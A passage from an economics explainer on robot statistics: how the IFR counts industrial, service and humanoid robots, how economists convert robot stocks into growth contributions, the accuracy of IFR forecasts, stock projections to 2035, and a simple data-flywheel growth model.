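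Company announcements are another source of differing counts. Suppose a maker announces orders for 5,000 humanoids and delivers 2,000 of them by the end of December. Of those delivered, 1,200 are no taller than 140 cm. Of the other 800, 100 go to households and another 150 work only by remote control. The maker could truthfully advertise 5,000 orders, a market tracker could record 2,000 shipments, and the IFR's headline count would include 550 robots.

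The IFR's form refers to the customer's site, so robots that a maker uses in its own laboratory or factory should not count, even if they work every day. A careless supplier might report a rented humanoid more than once if it starts work at several customers' sites in one year. Orders are the least reliable guide to the number in use because customers can cancel or postpone them.

For this reason, delivery figures in a publicly listed manufacturer's audited accounts are better evidence than its announcements, particularly if they are broken down by robot size and customer type. Without delivery figures, unit sales can be estimated by dividing humanoid revenue by an average price, but the estimate can be badly wrong when the manufacturer sells both small research models and full-size industrial ones in the same year.

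### Using the figures in a growth model

The published growth rates for professional robots were 48%, 30%, 9% and 24% in the four years from 2022 to 2025. Multiplying them together avoids comparing totals from different samples. It is the same method that statisticians use for price indices when the basket of goods changes. The average depends heavily on the starting year:

| Sales growth of professional robots | Average per year | Doubling time |
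|---|---|---|
| 2021–2025, from growth rates | 27% | 2.9 years |
| 2022–2025, from growth rates | 21% | 3.7 years |
| 2023–2025, from growth rates | 16% | 4.6 years |
| 2022–2025, from published totals | 17% | 4.5 years |

These are growth rates of sales, so the comparable industrial figure is the growth of installations, which averaged 3% a year between 2022 and 2025. The stock of professional service robots could be growing faster or slower than sales, depending on how long the robots last and how many were sold before 2022.

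Transport and logistics is the most useful category for a growth model. It is the largest and has 333 suppliers known to the IFR, so a single supplier is less likely to distort its figures than those of a category with a few thousand sales. Its sales grew by 14% and 21% in the last two years, an average of 17% a year. Sales of medical and inspection robots are too volatile to show a trend, and consumer robot sales mostly reflect the market for vacuum cleaners.

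There is no published growth rate for humanoids from a matched sample yet. Bank of America's forecasts for 2026 and 2030 imply that shipments would nearly double every year in between, but calibrating a growth model to a forecast would assume the result. The 7,000 sales in 2025 can serve as a lower limit on the starting value for full-size machines. The IFR asked suppliers for both 2024 and 2025 figures, so it may already be able to calculate a first growth rate, but the base is so small that one large order could change that rate by tens of percentage points.

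## How have economists put robot stocks into growth models?

Economists who measure robots' effect on growth almost always use the IFR's industrial stock, because the service-robot surveys do not produce a stock figure. Growth models also require the amount of capital the robots represent and the share of income that capital earns, and the IFR publishes neither. Some economists value the stock at market prices and find that robots contribute very little to growth. Others compare industries that bought many robots with industries that bought few, and usually find a contribution more than ten times larger.

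### From a count to a contribution

Growth accounting splits output growth into the contributions of labour, each kind of capital, and total factor productivity (TFP), the remainder that extra inputs do not explain. An input's contribution is its own growth multiplied by its share of income. If robots earned 2% of national income and robot capital grew by 10% in a year, robots would contribute 0.2 percentage points to growth. The method uses income shares because firms in competitive markets pay for each unit of an input roughly what the last unit adds to output.

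Cette, Spiezia and Nobile, in *The contribution of robots to productivity and GDP growth in advanced economies*, apply this method to 29 countries from 1960 to 2022. Their equation is:

contribution in year *t* = *α*(*t*) × [growth of *K*(*t*−1) − growth of *N*(*t*) − growth of *H*(*t*)]

*K*(*t*−1) is quality-adjusted robot capital at the end of the previous year. *N* is employment and *H* is average annual hours per worker, so the bracket gives the growth of robot capital per hour worked. *α* is income from robot capital as a share of GDP, averaged over the current and previous years. The result is robots' contribution to growth in output per hour.

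Getting from the IFR's count to *K* and *α* takes five steps:

1. Choose a stock. Cette and colleagues use the IFR's 12-year stock, while most other economists use 10% depreciation.
2. Multiply the stock by the average price of a robot. The prices that Cette and colleagues take from the IFR range from about $30,000 to $100,000. They exist for only a few countries, so the study applies the German price to all of Europe and the American price to most other countries.
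3. Divide by a price index that falls when robots improve, which turns the money value into a quality-adjusted quantity, *K*.
4. Calculate the user cost, which is what a year's use of a robot costs its owner.
5. Multiply the user cost by *K* and divide by GDP, which gives *α*.

The user cost comes from a formula that the economist Dale Jorgenson published in 1963:

user cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate − growth rate of the price)

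The annual user cost of a robot is the interest its owner gives up on the money, plus the value lost to wear, plus any further loss in value as new robots get cheaper. For a $50,000 robot with 4% interest, 10% depreciation and a price that falls by 8% a year, the user cost is 22% of the price, or $11,000. Cette and colleagues also tried depreciation rates of 5%, 15% and 20%, which made very little difference to their results.

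The quality adjustment in step 3 is much less certain. Between 1990 and 2005, the IFR's quality-adjusted price index for the United States fell by 11.1% a year, while the Bank of Japan's index for Japanese robots fell by 28.6% a year. Cette and colleagues use an American index for information-processing equipment, which fell by almost 8% a year. If a robot cost $100 in 1990, one of the same quality in 2005 would have cost about $30 on the index they chose, $17 on the IFR's, and less than $1 on the Bank of Japan's.

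Graetz and Michaels (2015) report in *Robots at Work* that average list prices in six rich countries roughly halved between 1990 and 2005, while quality-adjusted prices fell to about a fifth of their initial level. The ratio implies that the average robot became 2.5 times as good, or about 6% better each year. The IFR's price index stops in 2005, before factories bought most of the robots they use today.

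### What the world's robots are worth

In a January 2026 press release, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) put the market value of industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion, without specifying the year. The value almost certainly refers to 2024, when factories installed 542,076 robots, because the IFR had not yet released its 2025 count. That makes the average price about $30,800 per robot.

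At that price, the 5.08 million robots in use at the end of 2025 would cost $156 billion to replace. If the arm is a third of the cost of a complete system, as the IFR assumes, the complete systems would cost about $470 billion. Both figures value old robots at the price of new ones. With 10% depreciation, the stock is equivalent to 3.69 million new robots, worth about $114 billion, or $341 billion as complete systems.

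If the world produces about $110 trillion a year and its capital is worth three times as much, robots would make up about 0.05% of that capital, or 0.14% with their systems, even with every robot valued as new. The closest published comparison is with information and communication technology (ICT), meaning computers, software and telecoms equipment. In the countries studied by Cette and colleagues, the ICT capital stock was at least 50 times as large as the robot stock in 2021.

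The table applies the growth-accounting equation to the whole world, using the 22% user cost from the earlier example. Robot capital per hour worked grows by 16%, which is 9% growth in the number of robots plus 8% improvement in their quality, minus 1% growth in hours worked.

| | Robots alone | Robots with their systems |
|---|---|---|
| Value, all priced as new | $156 billion | $470 billion |
| User cost per year | $34 billion | $103 billion |
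| Share of world output | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| Contribution to yearly growth | 0.005 points | 0.015 points |

If the world economy grows by about 3% a year, robots account for at most half a percent of that growth. Even doubling robot capital in a single year would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the growth rate.

Cette and colleagues use robot prices alone and get contributions of the same size for individual countries. Between 2005 and 2022, robots added 0.0036 points a year in Germany, 0.0021 in the euro area and 0.0011 in the United States. The highest figure for any period among the large economies was Germany's 0.0088 points a year from 1995 to 2005.

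### Larger estimates from comparing industries

Graetz and Michaels compared 14 industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They recalculated the IFR's robot stock, assuming 10% annual depreciation, and divided it by hours worked. On average, robot density rose from 0.58 to 1.48 robots per million hours. They did not use robot prices to estimate how productive robots are.

Graetz and Michaels ranked industries by how many robots they gained for their size. Moving from the bottom to the top of the ranking was associated with 2.6 to 4.1 points more productivity growth a year, depending on which other factors they controlled for. But productive industries may be able to afford more robots, so Graetz and Michaels also predicted which industries would buy them using data from 1980, before robots were common. Their predictor was the share of each industry's work in occupations that robots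 could later take over, such as welding. The estimated link between robots and productivity growth was again positive.

Graetz and Michaels concluded that robots had added 0.37 percentage points a year to GDP growth and 0.36 points to labour productivity growth, which averaged 2% a year in the countries they studied. This is similar to the estimated contribution of steam power to British productivity growth between 1850 and 1910, about 0.35 points a year. The journal version, *Robots at Work* (2018), gives 0.36 points for labour productivity, while the London School of Economics' record of the article gives 0.37 for the same result.

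Cette and colleagues used these estimates to calculate robots' contribution a second way. They started from the 2015 paper's result that one more robot per million hours goes with about 14% higher labour productivity in industries that use robots. They attributed 24% of the effect to more capital and 76% to TFP, which can rise, for example, because robots make fewer mistakes.

| Contribution per year, 2005–2022, in points | From robot prices | From industry comparisons, capital only | From industry comparisons, capital and TFP |
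|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.0036 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Euro area | 0.0021 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| United States | 0.0011 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The first two columns measure the same thing but differ by a factor of about 30 to 40. Cette and colleagues suggest that the price index may miss improvements in robots, that the IFR may undervalue them, or that Graetz and Michaels overestimate their effect. They think undervaluation explains most of the gap, since robots' share of GDP in 2021 was six to nine times as large by the second method. Pricing the whole system instead of the arm would roughly triple the price-based share but close only part of that gap.

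A simple check suggests that the estimates from industry comparisons are too high. The published robot density implies that American factories had about 400,000 robots at the end of 2024, so they cannot have added more than about 24,000 a year on average over the previous 17 years. If American output averaged roughly $18 trillion a year, 0.16 percentage points of growth is about $29 billion of extra output from each year's additional robots. Each of those robots would have to add more than $1 million a year. A complete system costs about $300,000 at the top of the IFR's price range. Some robots may be that profitable, but if the average one were, factories would probably have bought far more of them.

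A study by Jungmittag and Pesole has the same problem. According to ITIF (2019), an American technology-policy think tank, it covered nine manufacturing industries in 12 European countries and found 0.16 robots for every €1 million of non-ICT capital. Doubling that ratio was associated with 6.9% higher labour productivity. If each robot cost €100,000, robots would make up only 1.6% of this capital. If non-ICT capital also earned a third of the industries' income, growth accounting would predict that doubling the robots raises labour productivity by about 0.4%. The likeliest explanation for both results is that factories buy robots when they are also reorganising production or buying better software, so the estimated effect of robots includes the effects of those changes.

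### Later studies found smaller effects

Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2024), in *Robots at work?*, repeated the analysis by Graetz and Michaels using only industries that adopt robots in significant numbers. The estimated effect on labour productivity fell by half, and the effect on wages changed from positive to negative. The choice of industries matters because robots are unevenly spread. Between 1993 and 2007, robot density rose by about 8.1 robots per million hours in transport equipment, but by just over 0.02 in the median combination of country and industry. Much of the original comparison is therefore between car factories and sectors such as construction and education, where productivity differs for many other reasons. Graetz and Michaels tested for this by allowing each industry its own trend, and still found a smaller positive effect.

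The effect also seems to have weakened over time. Almeida and Sequeira (2024), in *Robots at work*, found that robot density raised productivity growth much less after 2008 than before. Applying the original estimate to today's much larger stock would therefore probably overpredict growth. Graetz and Michaels' main specification is also hard to extrapolate because it uses an industry's rank rather than its number of robots. If every industry doubled its robot purchases, neither the ranking nor the predicted effect would change.

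The widest review, Schneider's *Do robots boost productivity?* (2025), combines 1,849 estimates from 85 studies. Of these estimates, 57% are positive and statistically significant, 3% are negative and significant, and the rest are not significant. On a common scale from −1 to +1, where 0.07 is the usual threshold for a small effect, the plain average is 0.09. It falls to 0.01 when more precise estimates get more weight, which suggests that researchers and journals favour positive results. Schneider concludes that robots have given productivity "at best, a small boost" so far, and finds signs of diminishing returns. He writes in a personal capacity but works for VDMA, an association that houses the IFR's statistical department and whose members would presumably have preferred a larger effect.

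Schneider's scale measures how closely robots and productivity move together, not how many percentage points of growth robots add, so his average cannot go directly into a growth model. The studies he reviews also differ on poorer countries. One finds no productivity gain outside industrialised countries, while another finds that robots contribute more in emerging economies than in rich ones. This difference matters for any world forecast because China has 43% of the robot stock, and Graetz and Michaels had to leave it out for lack of comparable data.

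The price-based estimates look too low because they leave out most of the system and any effect on TFP, while the industry comparisons look too high. A plausible range for rich countries is about 0.01 to 0.2 points a year, and the later studies point to the lower half of it. This agrees with *Growth Factors in Developed Countries* (Cette, Devillard and Spiezia, 2021), which splits the growth of 30 economies since 1960 into its sources and finds that the main drivers were education, TFP and capital other than ICT and robots.

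### A model in which robots replace workers

Growth accounting measures past contributions but does not predict what firms will do if robots get cheaper. For that, Graetz and Michaels use a model with two industries, one that employs robots and workers and another that employs only workers. Output in the industry with robots is:

output = (*R*ᵖ + *L*ᵖ)^(1/*p*), where *p* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

*R* is the number of robots, *L* is labour, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily robots replace workers. If *σ* is 2, a 1% fall in the cost of a robot relative to wages makes firms use about 2% more robots per worker. In the model, firms can rent as many robots as they want at a given yearly cost.

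*R* comes from the IFR's stock, and the IFR's price indices show how the cost of a robot changed up to 2005. But *σ* has to be estimated from how firms responded to that change, and the estimate depends heavily on how economists account for robot quality. Between 1993 and 2007, robot density rose by a factor of 2.55, while quality-adjusted prices roughly halved by 2005. If nothing else changed, *σ* would be about 1.35 (ln 2.55 ÷ ln 2). But if each year's robots were also 6% better than the last, quality-adjusted density rose about sixfold, and *σ* would be about 2.6. Both values assume that lower prices caused all the growth in density. Robots that could do new jobs would have sold better even at the old price, so *σ* could be lower.

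In the model, cheaper robots do not always reduce employment. They replace workers, but they also make the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it. Employment in the industry with robots rises if the extra sales create more jobs than the robots replace, and falls if they create fewer.

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American commuting zones, which are areas where people live and work. The IFR has no robot counts for such small areas, so they estimated each zone's exposure from the industries its people worked in. As a made-up example, if the car industry added 20 robots per 1,000 workers nationally and 10% of a zone's workers built cars, the zone's exposure would be 2 robots per 1,000 workers. To separate the effect of robots from that of local slumps, they used robot adoption in other countries to predict adoption in the United States.

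Employment and wages did worse in the zones with more exposure to robots, according to the summary in *Robots and employment evidence from Italy* (2020). It also reports that Dauth and colleagues found no effect on total employment in Germany, because gains in other sectors made up for the jobs lost in manufacturing. Neither result measures how much robots contribute to growth. Comparing places also misses nationwide effects, such as cheaper cars for people in zones with no robots. The results are more useful for checking whether a growth model predicts realistic changes in employment and wages.

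### When a small share of income misleads

Robots' 0.09% share of world output limits their contribution to growth only as long as the share stays small. Falling prices can raise the contribution even without new uses for robots. If robots improved as fast as the Bank of Japan's index implies, the user cost would be 43% of the price instead of 22%, and quality-adjusted capital per hour would grow by about 37% a year. The contribution in the world example would rise from 0.015 to about 0.07 percentage points. That is probably too high, because the fences, conveyors and engineering around a robot are unlikely to have improved as quickly.

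A larger change is possible if robots can replace workers easily. In the model, when robots get cheaper, the ratio of robot income to labour income rises if *σ* is above 1 and falls if *σ* is below 1. The table assumes that robots account for 1% of an industry's costs and that the cost of using a robot for a year then falls by 80%, with wages unchanged.

| *σ* | Robots' share of costs afterwards | Fall in the cost of output |
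|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% |

A forecaster who applied robots' current 1% share to a distant year would predict a 1.6% fall in costs whatever the value of *σ*. That would be about right if *σ* were low, but too small by a factor of more than six if *σ* were 3. Year-by-year growth accounting would capture the change because it recalculates robots' share each year.

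Even if a robot can match a worker at one task, *σ* may not be high for the whole industry, because, as Graetz and Michaels point out, it also depends on how easily a firm can substitute one task for another. If robots do all the welding but people still have to fit the wiring, cheaper welding robots won't increase car production much, because the work robots can't do limits output. Robots' share of income can then shrink as their number grows. The diminishing returns that Schneider found are consistent with this, although they could also mean that factories automated the most profitable tasks first.

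The constraint would disappear if machines could do every task. Schneider describes a model by the economist Growiec in which output depends on hardware, meaning machines and human muscle, and software, meaning programs and human thought. Under full automation, the economy grows as fast as programmable hardware accumulates. In 2021, Nordhaus concluded that such growth would arrive only in the distant future, if at all. In the accounting equation, robots' share of income would approach 100%, and their contribution to growth would be close to the growth rate of robot capital. At the 2025 rate, that would be about 9% a year before any improvement in quality, instead of a few hundredths of a percentage point.

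## What do present growth rates imply if nothing changes?

The current growth rate of the world's robot numbers depends on the series and years a forecaster picks, and the implied doubling time can be less than seven years or as long as twenty. The table calculates doubling times from four growth rates that could each be taken as the current trend.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after ten years |
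|---|---|---|---|
| Stock, 2025 | 9% | 8.0 years | 2.4 |
| Installations, 2025 | 11% | 6.6 years | 2.8 |
| Installations, average 2021–2025 | 3.5% | 20 years | 1.4 |
| Installations, IFR forecast 2025–2029 | 7.5% | 9.6 years | 2.1 |

The 3.5% is the average annual growth in installations from 2021 to 2025, when they rose from 526,144 to 603,000, a factor of 1.146. The 7.5% is the average annual growth that IFR expects from 2025 to 2029, with 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or 1.337 times the 2025 figure. The 3.5% average is only a third of 2025's growth because installations were flat in the three years before. Measured from 2020, the average would be 9%.

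### Stock growth will move towards installation growth

Growth models usually need a growth rate for the robot stock, but the present 9% can last only if installations also grow by about 9% a year.

If installations grow by 3.5% a year for 12 years, the service life that the IFR assumes, the stock will then also be growing by 3.5% a year. The stock is the sum of the last 12 years of installations, and each of those yearly figures is 3.5% larger than the one that held its place a year earlier. Earlier installations no longer affect the growth rate, because those robots have left the count.

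The stock is now growing faster than 3.5% a year because the IFR is still removing from its count robots bought in the early 2010s, when factories bought fewer. In 2025 factories installed 3.4 robots for every one it removed. If installations had grown steadily by 3.5% a year, the ratio would have been 1.5.

The IFR will remove about 221,000 robots from its stock estimate in 2026, 254,000 in 2027, 304,000 in 2028 and 400,000 in 2029, which are the installations of 2014 to 2017. The 2016 figure is from IFR's *World Robotics 2022* (2022). If installations grow by the same percentage each year between the forecasts for 2026 and 2029, factories will install about 702,000 robots in 2027 and 752,000 in 2028. Over the four years, they would install 2.92 million robots while 1.18 million are removed, bringing the stock to about 6.8 million at the end of 2029. Stock growth would slow from 8.5% in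 2026 to 6.3% in 2029, even though installations grow by about 7% a year.

The same calculation works for other paths:

| Installations after 2025 | Stock growth, 2026 | 2029 | 2037 | Stock, end of 2029 | Stock, end of 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 603,000 | 7.5% | 3.3% | 0% | 6.3 million | 7.2 million |
| +3.5% a year | 7.9% | 4.7% | 3.5% | 6.5 million | 9.0 million |
| IFR forecast, then +7.2% a year | 8.5% | 6.3% | 7% | 6.8 million | 11.8 million |
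| +11% a year | 8.8% | 7.9% | 11% | 7.1 million | 15.1 million |

Even if annual installations stay at their 2025 level, the stock will grow by 7.5% in 2026. The four paths differ by only 12% in 2029 but by a factor of two in 2037. Forecasts of the stock are therefore fairly reliable for the next few years whatever happens to demand, but for the late 2030s they depend almost entirely on installation growth.

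The projection also depends on the assumed service life. On the IFR's forecast, the stock at the end of 2029 would be 5.1 million if robots last 8 years and 7.8 million if they last 15. Average annual growth over the four years would be 6.8% in the first case and 8.6% in the second, compared with 7.6% under the 12-year rule.

### How good the IFR's forecasts have been

The IFR's annual report usually contains a forecast for the current year and another for three years later. Comparing these forecasts with the latest installation figures shows how accurate they were for every year from 2016 to 2025 except 2018. The forecasts from the first three editions come from IFR (2016), IFR's *How robots conquer industry worldwide* (2017) and the trade magazine *Manufacturing AUTOMATION*, which reported the 2018 outlook.

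| Edition | Same year: forecast | Outcome | Error | Three years ahead: forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 290,000 | 304,000 | −5% | 414,000 | 391,000 | +6% |
| 2017 | 346,000 | 400,000 | −14% | 521,000 | 389,000 | +34% |
| 2018 | – | – | – | 630,000 | 526,000 | +20% |
| 2019 | 421,000 | 391,000 | +8% | 584,000 | 553,000 | +6% |
| 2021 | 435,000 | 526,000 | −17% | 500,000 | 542,000 | −8% |
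| 2022 | 570,000 | 553,000 | +3% | 690,000 | 603,000 | +14% |
| 2023 | 590,000 | 541,000 | +9% | over 700,000 | due 2026 | – |
| 2024 | 541,000 | 542,000 | 0% | – | – | – |
| 2025 | 575,000 | 603,000 | −5% | over 700,000 | due 2028 | – |

The same-year forecasts missed by 7.5% on average. Four were too low, three too high and one almost exact, so they show little bias (the average error was −2.5%). The misses are still surprisingly large, because the IFR publishes these forecasts in September or October, when most of the year is over. The worst came in October 2021, when the IFR forecast 435,000 installations for that year (IFR, 2021) and 500,000 for 2024 (main press release, IFR, 2021). Factories installed more than 500,000 robots in 2021.

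Part of the problem is that the IFR's forecasts start from uncertain totals. In April 2019, AgriTechTomorrow's *OUTLOOK on World Robotics Report 2019 by IFR* (2019) gave the IFR's preliminary total for 2018 as 384,000 robots, up 1% from 2017. By the autumn the IFR's total was 422,271, up 6%. That 10% revision is larger than the average same-year forecast error.

China explains most of the latest forecast error. In the 2025 edition, Müller considered growth of around 10% a year achievable there, which would have meant about 325,000 installations in 2025. Chinese factories installed 354,000. The extra 29,000 robots roughly equal the whole difference between the world forecast of 575,000 and the actual total.

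The three-year forecasts do have an upward bias. Five of the six were too high, and the average error across all six was an overestimate of 12%. The forecast growth rates were further off than the levels. On average, the IFR expected installations to grow by about 11% a year over the following three years, and they grew by about 5%. Bauer (2016), in *Foreword WR Industrial Robots 2016*, called that year's estimates "rather conservative". The forecast for 2016 itself did turn out too low, but growth over the next three years averaged 9%, below the 13% expected.

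Only the 2019 edition got the growth rate right, at 12% a year for 2020 to 2022. Müller made that forecast in *Strong performance in the US, Europe and Japan drives global industrial robot*, on the condition that the world economy would be more stable in 2020. The pandemic followed, but installations still grew by 12% a year because of the boom in 2021. The condition was not met, so the forecast's accuracy is weak evidence for the method.

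The stock forecasts were much more accurate, for the reason given above. In 2017 the IFR forecast 3.05 million robots in use at the end of 2020. Its *World Robotics 2021* (2021) reported 3.0 million, although installations in 2020 were a quarter below their own forecast. In 2016 the IFR had forecast 2.59 million for the end of 2019, and the first published figure was 2.7 million.

The IFR forecasts 806,000 installations for 2029. If that is too high by 12%, the average error of its past six forecasts, the outcome would be about 720,000, or growth of 4.5% a year from 2025. Without the forecast for 2020, which the pandemic made look worse, the average error is 8%, and the outcome would be about 750,000, or 5.6% a year. If the error fell anywhere within the range of the past six, installations in 2029 could be between 600,000 and 870,000. Six forecasts with overlapping periods are a small sample,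 so the average correction is only a rough guide, but the IFR's record does not rule out the low end of that range, which would mean no growth for four years.

The federation's general assurances are less useful than its numbers. Every edition since 2023 has included a nearly identical statement that there is no indication of the long-term growth trend coming to an end. The statement appeared in *Executive Summary World Robotics 2023 Industrial Robots* (Müller, 2023) just before two flat years, and in *Executive summary World Robotics 2024 Industrial Robots* (Müller, 2024) in the middle of them.

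### Exponential or S-shaped growth

All the doubling times above assume exponential growth, in which the percentage stays the same for ever. Most technologies that people adopt once and then merely replace follow an S-shaped path instead. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

stock(*t*) = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*K* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the year in which the stock reaches half of it, and *r* is the initial growth rate, when the stock is far below the ceiling. The growth rate in any year is roughly *r* × (1 − stock ÷ *K*), so it falls as the stock grows. At 5% of the ceiling, growth is still almost exponential.

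Each curve can be fitted to the official stock with a straight line, through the logarithm of the stock for exponential growth and through the logarithm of stock ÷ (*K* − stock) for a logistic curve with a given ceiling *K*. The table gives the typical distance (root mean square) between each fitted curve and the official figures, for fits that start in 2015 and in 2010. The projections for 2035 use the fits that start in 2015.

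| Curve | Typical error, 2015–2025 | Typical error, 2010–2025 | Projected stock, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.7% | 3.6% | 17.0 million |
| Logistic, ceiling of 20 million | 1.8% | 4.3% | 11.6 million |
| Logistic, ceiling of 10 million | 1.3% | 6.0% | 8.5 million |

For data starting in 2015, the logistic curves fit better than the exponential, and the one with the lower ceiling fits best. The exponential curve is 5% too high in 2025. For data starting in 2010, the order reverses, because growth in the stock rose from 7% in 2012 to 16% in 2017 and a logistic curve's percentage growth rate can only fall. Five more years of data are thus enough to change which curve fits best, and the projections for 2035 differ by a factor of two. These fitting errors are all small next to the uncertainty about the stock itself, since assuming an 8-year service life would lower the stock estimate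 by 23%.

The slowdown suggested by fits to recent data should not be dismissed, but it partly reflects flat annual installations from 2021 to 2024, and a ceiling estimated from such a period can be badly wrong. For example, by the IFR's 2016 figures, the stock grew by about 6% a year from 1990 to 1995, by a little over 4% a year from 1995 to 2005, and by 3% a year from 2005 to 2010, when it reached 1.06 million. A forecaster in 2010 who drew a straight line through those falling growth rates would have found a ceiling of about 1.5 million robots. The stock passed that level in 2015 and is now more than three times as large. The earlier slowdown was partly a statistical effect, because Japan had stopped adding dedicated machines to its count, and partly a result of the financial crisis. The rest of the forecast's error would have come from China's purchases, which the older data could not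 have predicted.

A physical limit must still exist somewhere, since factories have a finite amount of work for robots to do. One way to get a sense of the distance is to ask when the world would reach South Korea's density of 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The world average for 2025 is 152, so density has to rise by a factor of 7.0. With employment fixed, density grows as fast as the stock, and the time needed at 9% a year is:

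ln(1,066 ÷ 152) ÷ ln(1.09) = 1.948 ÷ 0.0862 = about 23 years

It would take 27 years at 7.5% annual growth and 57 years at 3.5%. The employment figures behind the world average are unreliable, but using the larger workforce implied by the 2024 density would add only about half a year. If the stock grew 9% a year and the workforce shrank 1% a year, the time would fall to about 20 years.

At that point the world would have about 36 million industrial robots. If the stock had grown by 9% a year until then, factories would be installing about 4.6 million robots a year. Keeping the stock constant afterwards would take only 3 million a year, a twelfth of the total, so the robot industry would have to shrink by a third. Steady exponential growth up to a ceiling is therefore unlikely. Suppliers would see the limit coming and stop adding capacity well before it, so growth would slow gradually. South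 Korea's density is a poor guess at the ceiling, because few countries have so much of their manufacturing in electronics and cars.

### A baseline for the next ten years

In a defensible baseline, installations grow by 3.5% to 7.5% a year from their 2025 level. Under the 12-year rule, the stock would reach 6.5 to 6.8 million robots at the end of 2029 and about 8.4 to 10.2 million at the end of 2035. It would double from its 2025 level in 10 to 15 years, compared with the 8 years implied by 9% growth.

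The upper end is the IFR's forecast, which, judging by past errors, is more likely to be too high than too low. The lower end is the average since 2021. Correcting the forecast for its usual bias gives 4.5% to 5.6% a year, which lies between the two, so a model that needs a single number could reasonably use a rate in that range.

Installations grew by 9% a year between 2015 and 2025, so some readers will find the range too low. That average combines growth of 18% a year in China, which installed only 68,556 robots in 2015, with 3% a year everywhere else. If China kept growing at 18% for another ten years, it would install more than 1.8 million robots a year, three times current worldwide installations. That could happen, but forecasting it requires an argument about where the robots would go, which a baseline should not assume.

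The range depends mostly on China for the same reason. If installations grow by 10% a year in China and 3% a year in the rest of the world, the world total in 2029 will be about 800,000, almost exactly the IFR's forecast. If installations in China grow by only 5% a year, the total will be about 710,000, which is growth of 4.2% a year. If they stopped growing and the rest of the world kept to 3%, the total would rise by only 1.3% a year. In 2024 the IFR saw potential for growth of 5% to 10% a year in China until 2027, according to The Robot Report's *IFR World Robotics report says 4M robots are operating in factories globally* (2024). A year later it saw potential for 10% a year until 2028, according to The Robot Report's *IFR* (2025).

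The baseline also assumes no worldwide slump. In 2009 installations fell by almost half, and although they recovered within a year, two such years would push the stock below the range. The baseline further assumes that the IFR keeps counting the same way, with a 12-year service life and the same coverage of Chinese suppliers. If the federation began to include more of the robots that China's statistics bureau reports, recorded growth would jump without any change in factories. Finally, the baseline covers only the number of robots, so if each new robot does more work than the last, robot capital will grow faster than the range suggests.

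## What can robot counts tell us about a data flywheel?

The baseline of 3.5% to 7.5% growth a year in installations assumes that no new feedback speeds up growth. One possible feedback is the data flywheel, in which working robots record data, developers use it to improve the robots' software, and the better robots sell in larger numbers and record more data.

Grannen, Pan and colleagues tested part of this loop in *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025), using a single robot in the East Asia Library, where most books are in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. For two weeks the robot photographed shelves, and an AI model read the titles and call numbers. A program compared the readings with the library's catalogue and kept only those that matched. The researchers then retrained the model on the accumulated images and used it for the next round of scanning. After 2,103 shelves, its score for identifying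 books had risen from 32.0% to 71.8%.

The library experiment shows that deployment can improve a robot. For a flywheel to speed up growth in the number of robots, customers must also buy more of them because the robots have improved, and an experiment with one robot in one library cannot test that.

### A minimal model

The model below is an illustration, not an estimate. It makes three assumptions:

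- The number of robots that firms want grows at a yearly rate *g*₀ for reasons unrelated to fleet data, such as rising wages or cheaper arms.
- Firms also want more robots when robots become more capable. If capability rises by 1%, demand rises by *e*%.
- Capability rises with all the data that the fleet has recorded so far. If the data grow by 1%, capability rises by *b*%.

If the fleet grows steadily at a rate *g* and each robot records the same amount every year, the accumulated data eventually grow at *g* too. Capability then grows at *b* × *g*, which adds *e* × *b* × *g* to the growth of demand:

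*g* = *g*₀ + *e* × *b* × *g*, so *g* = *g*₀ ÷ (1 − *e* × *b*)

The formula holds when *e* × *b* is below 1; at 1 or above, growth has no steady rate.

Suppose *e* is 2 and *b* is 0.25, so that *e* × *b* is 0.5. With *g*₀ at 3.5%, the extra data from that growth add another 1.75 points, the data from those additional robots add 0.875 points, and so on. The sum is 7%. The effect is modest for small values of *e* × *b* and grows quickly near 1:

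| *e* × *b* | Growth per year if *g*₀ is 3.5% | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| 0.25 | 4.7% | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 7% | 10 years |
| 0.75 | 14% | 5.3 years |
| 0.9 | 35% | 2.3 years |

These rates describe a flywheel that has been running for a long time. When a fleet has only recently started recording, its data grow much faster than the number of robots. Suppose the data so far equal five years of recording by the present fleet. One more year then adds 20%, and with *g*₀ at 3.5% and *e* × *b* at 0.5, the number of robots would grow by 13.5% a year at first. Growth would fall to about 10% after ten years and take several decades to approach 7%. The start of a flywheel could therefore look like an ordinary investment boom, with a burst of growth that fades.

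### Two explanations for the same growth

Suppose the robot stock grows by 7% a year. That rate fits a *g*₀ of 7% with no feedback and a *g*₀ of 3.5% with *e* × *b* at 0.5 equally well. One growth rate cannot determine both *g*₀ and *e* × *b*, and more years of growth at the same rate would not help.

The difference still matters for a forecast. If a slump in car factories cut *g*₀ by one percentage point, growth would eventually fall to 6% without feedback and to 5% with it. The feedback would amplify a rise in *g*₀ by the same factor.

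Few robots returned training data a decade ago, so if *g*₀ were constant, a change in growth since then might reveal the feedback. But installations grew by 17% a year from 2010 to 2018 and by 1% a year from 2021 to 2024, and any effect of fleet data would have to be distinguished from swings of that size.

Comparing robots that return data with robots that do not is more promising. If underlying demand for both kinds grows equally fast, the number of robots that return no data grows at *g*₀ and the number that return data grows at *g*₀ ÷ (1 − *e* × *b*). Growth rates of 7% and 14% would imply that *e* × *b* is 0.5.

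Comparing the growth of robots that return data with the growth of those that don't could mislead for three reasons. Robots that return data are usually newer models, which may sell better because of their cameras or price. Robots that return nothing may also run software trained on other robots' data. And sales can move from one kind to the other. Suppose there are 100,000 robots of each kind, and over a year the data-returning robots grow by 10% while the others do not grow at all. The total grows by 5%, which could be the same as it would have grown without any data. In that case, the difference between the two groups would look like a strong flywheel, although firms had only switched products.

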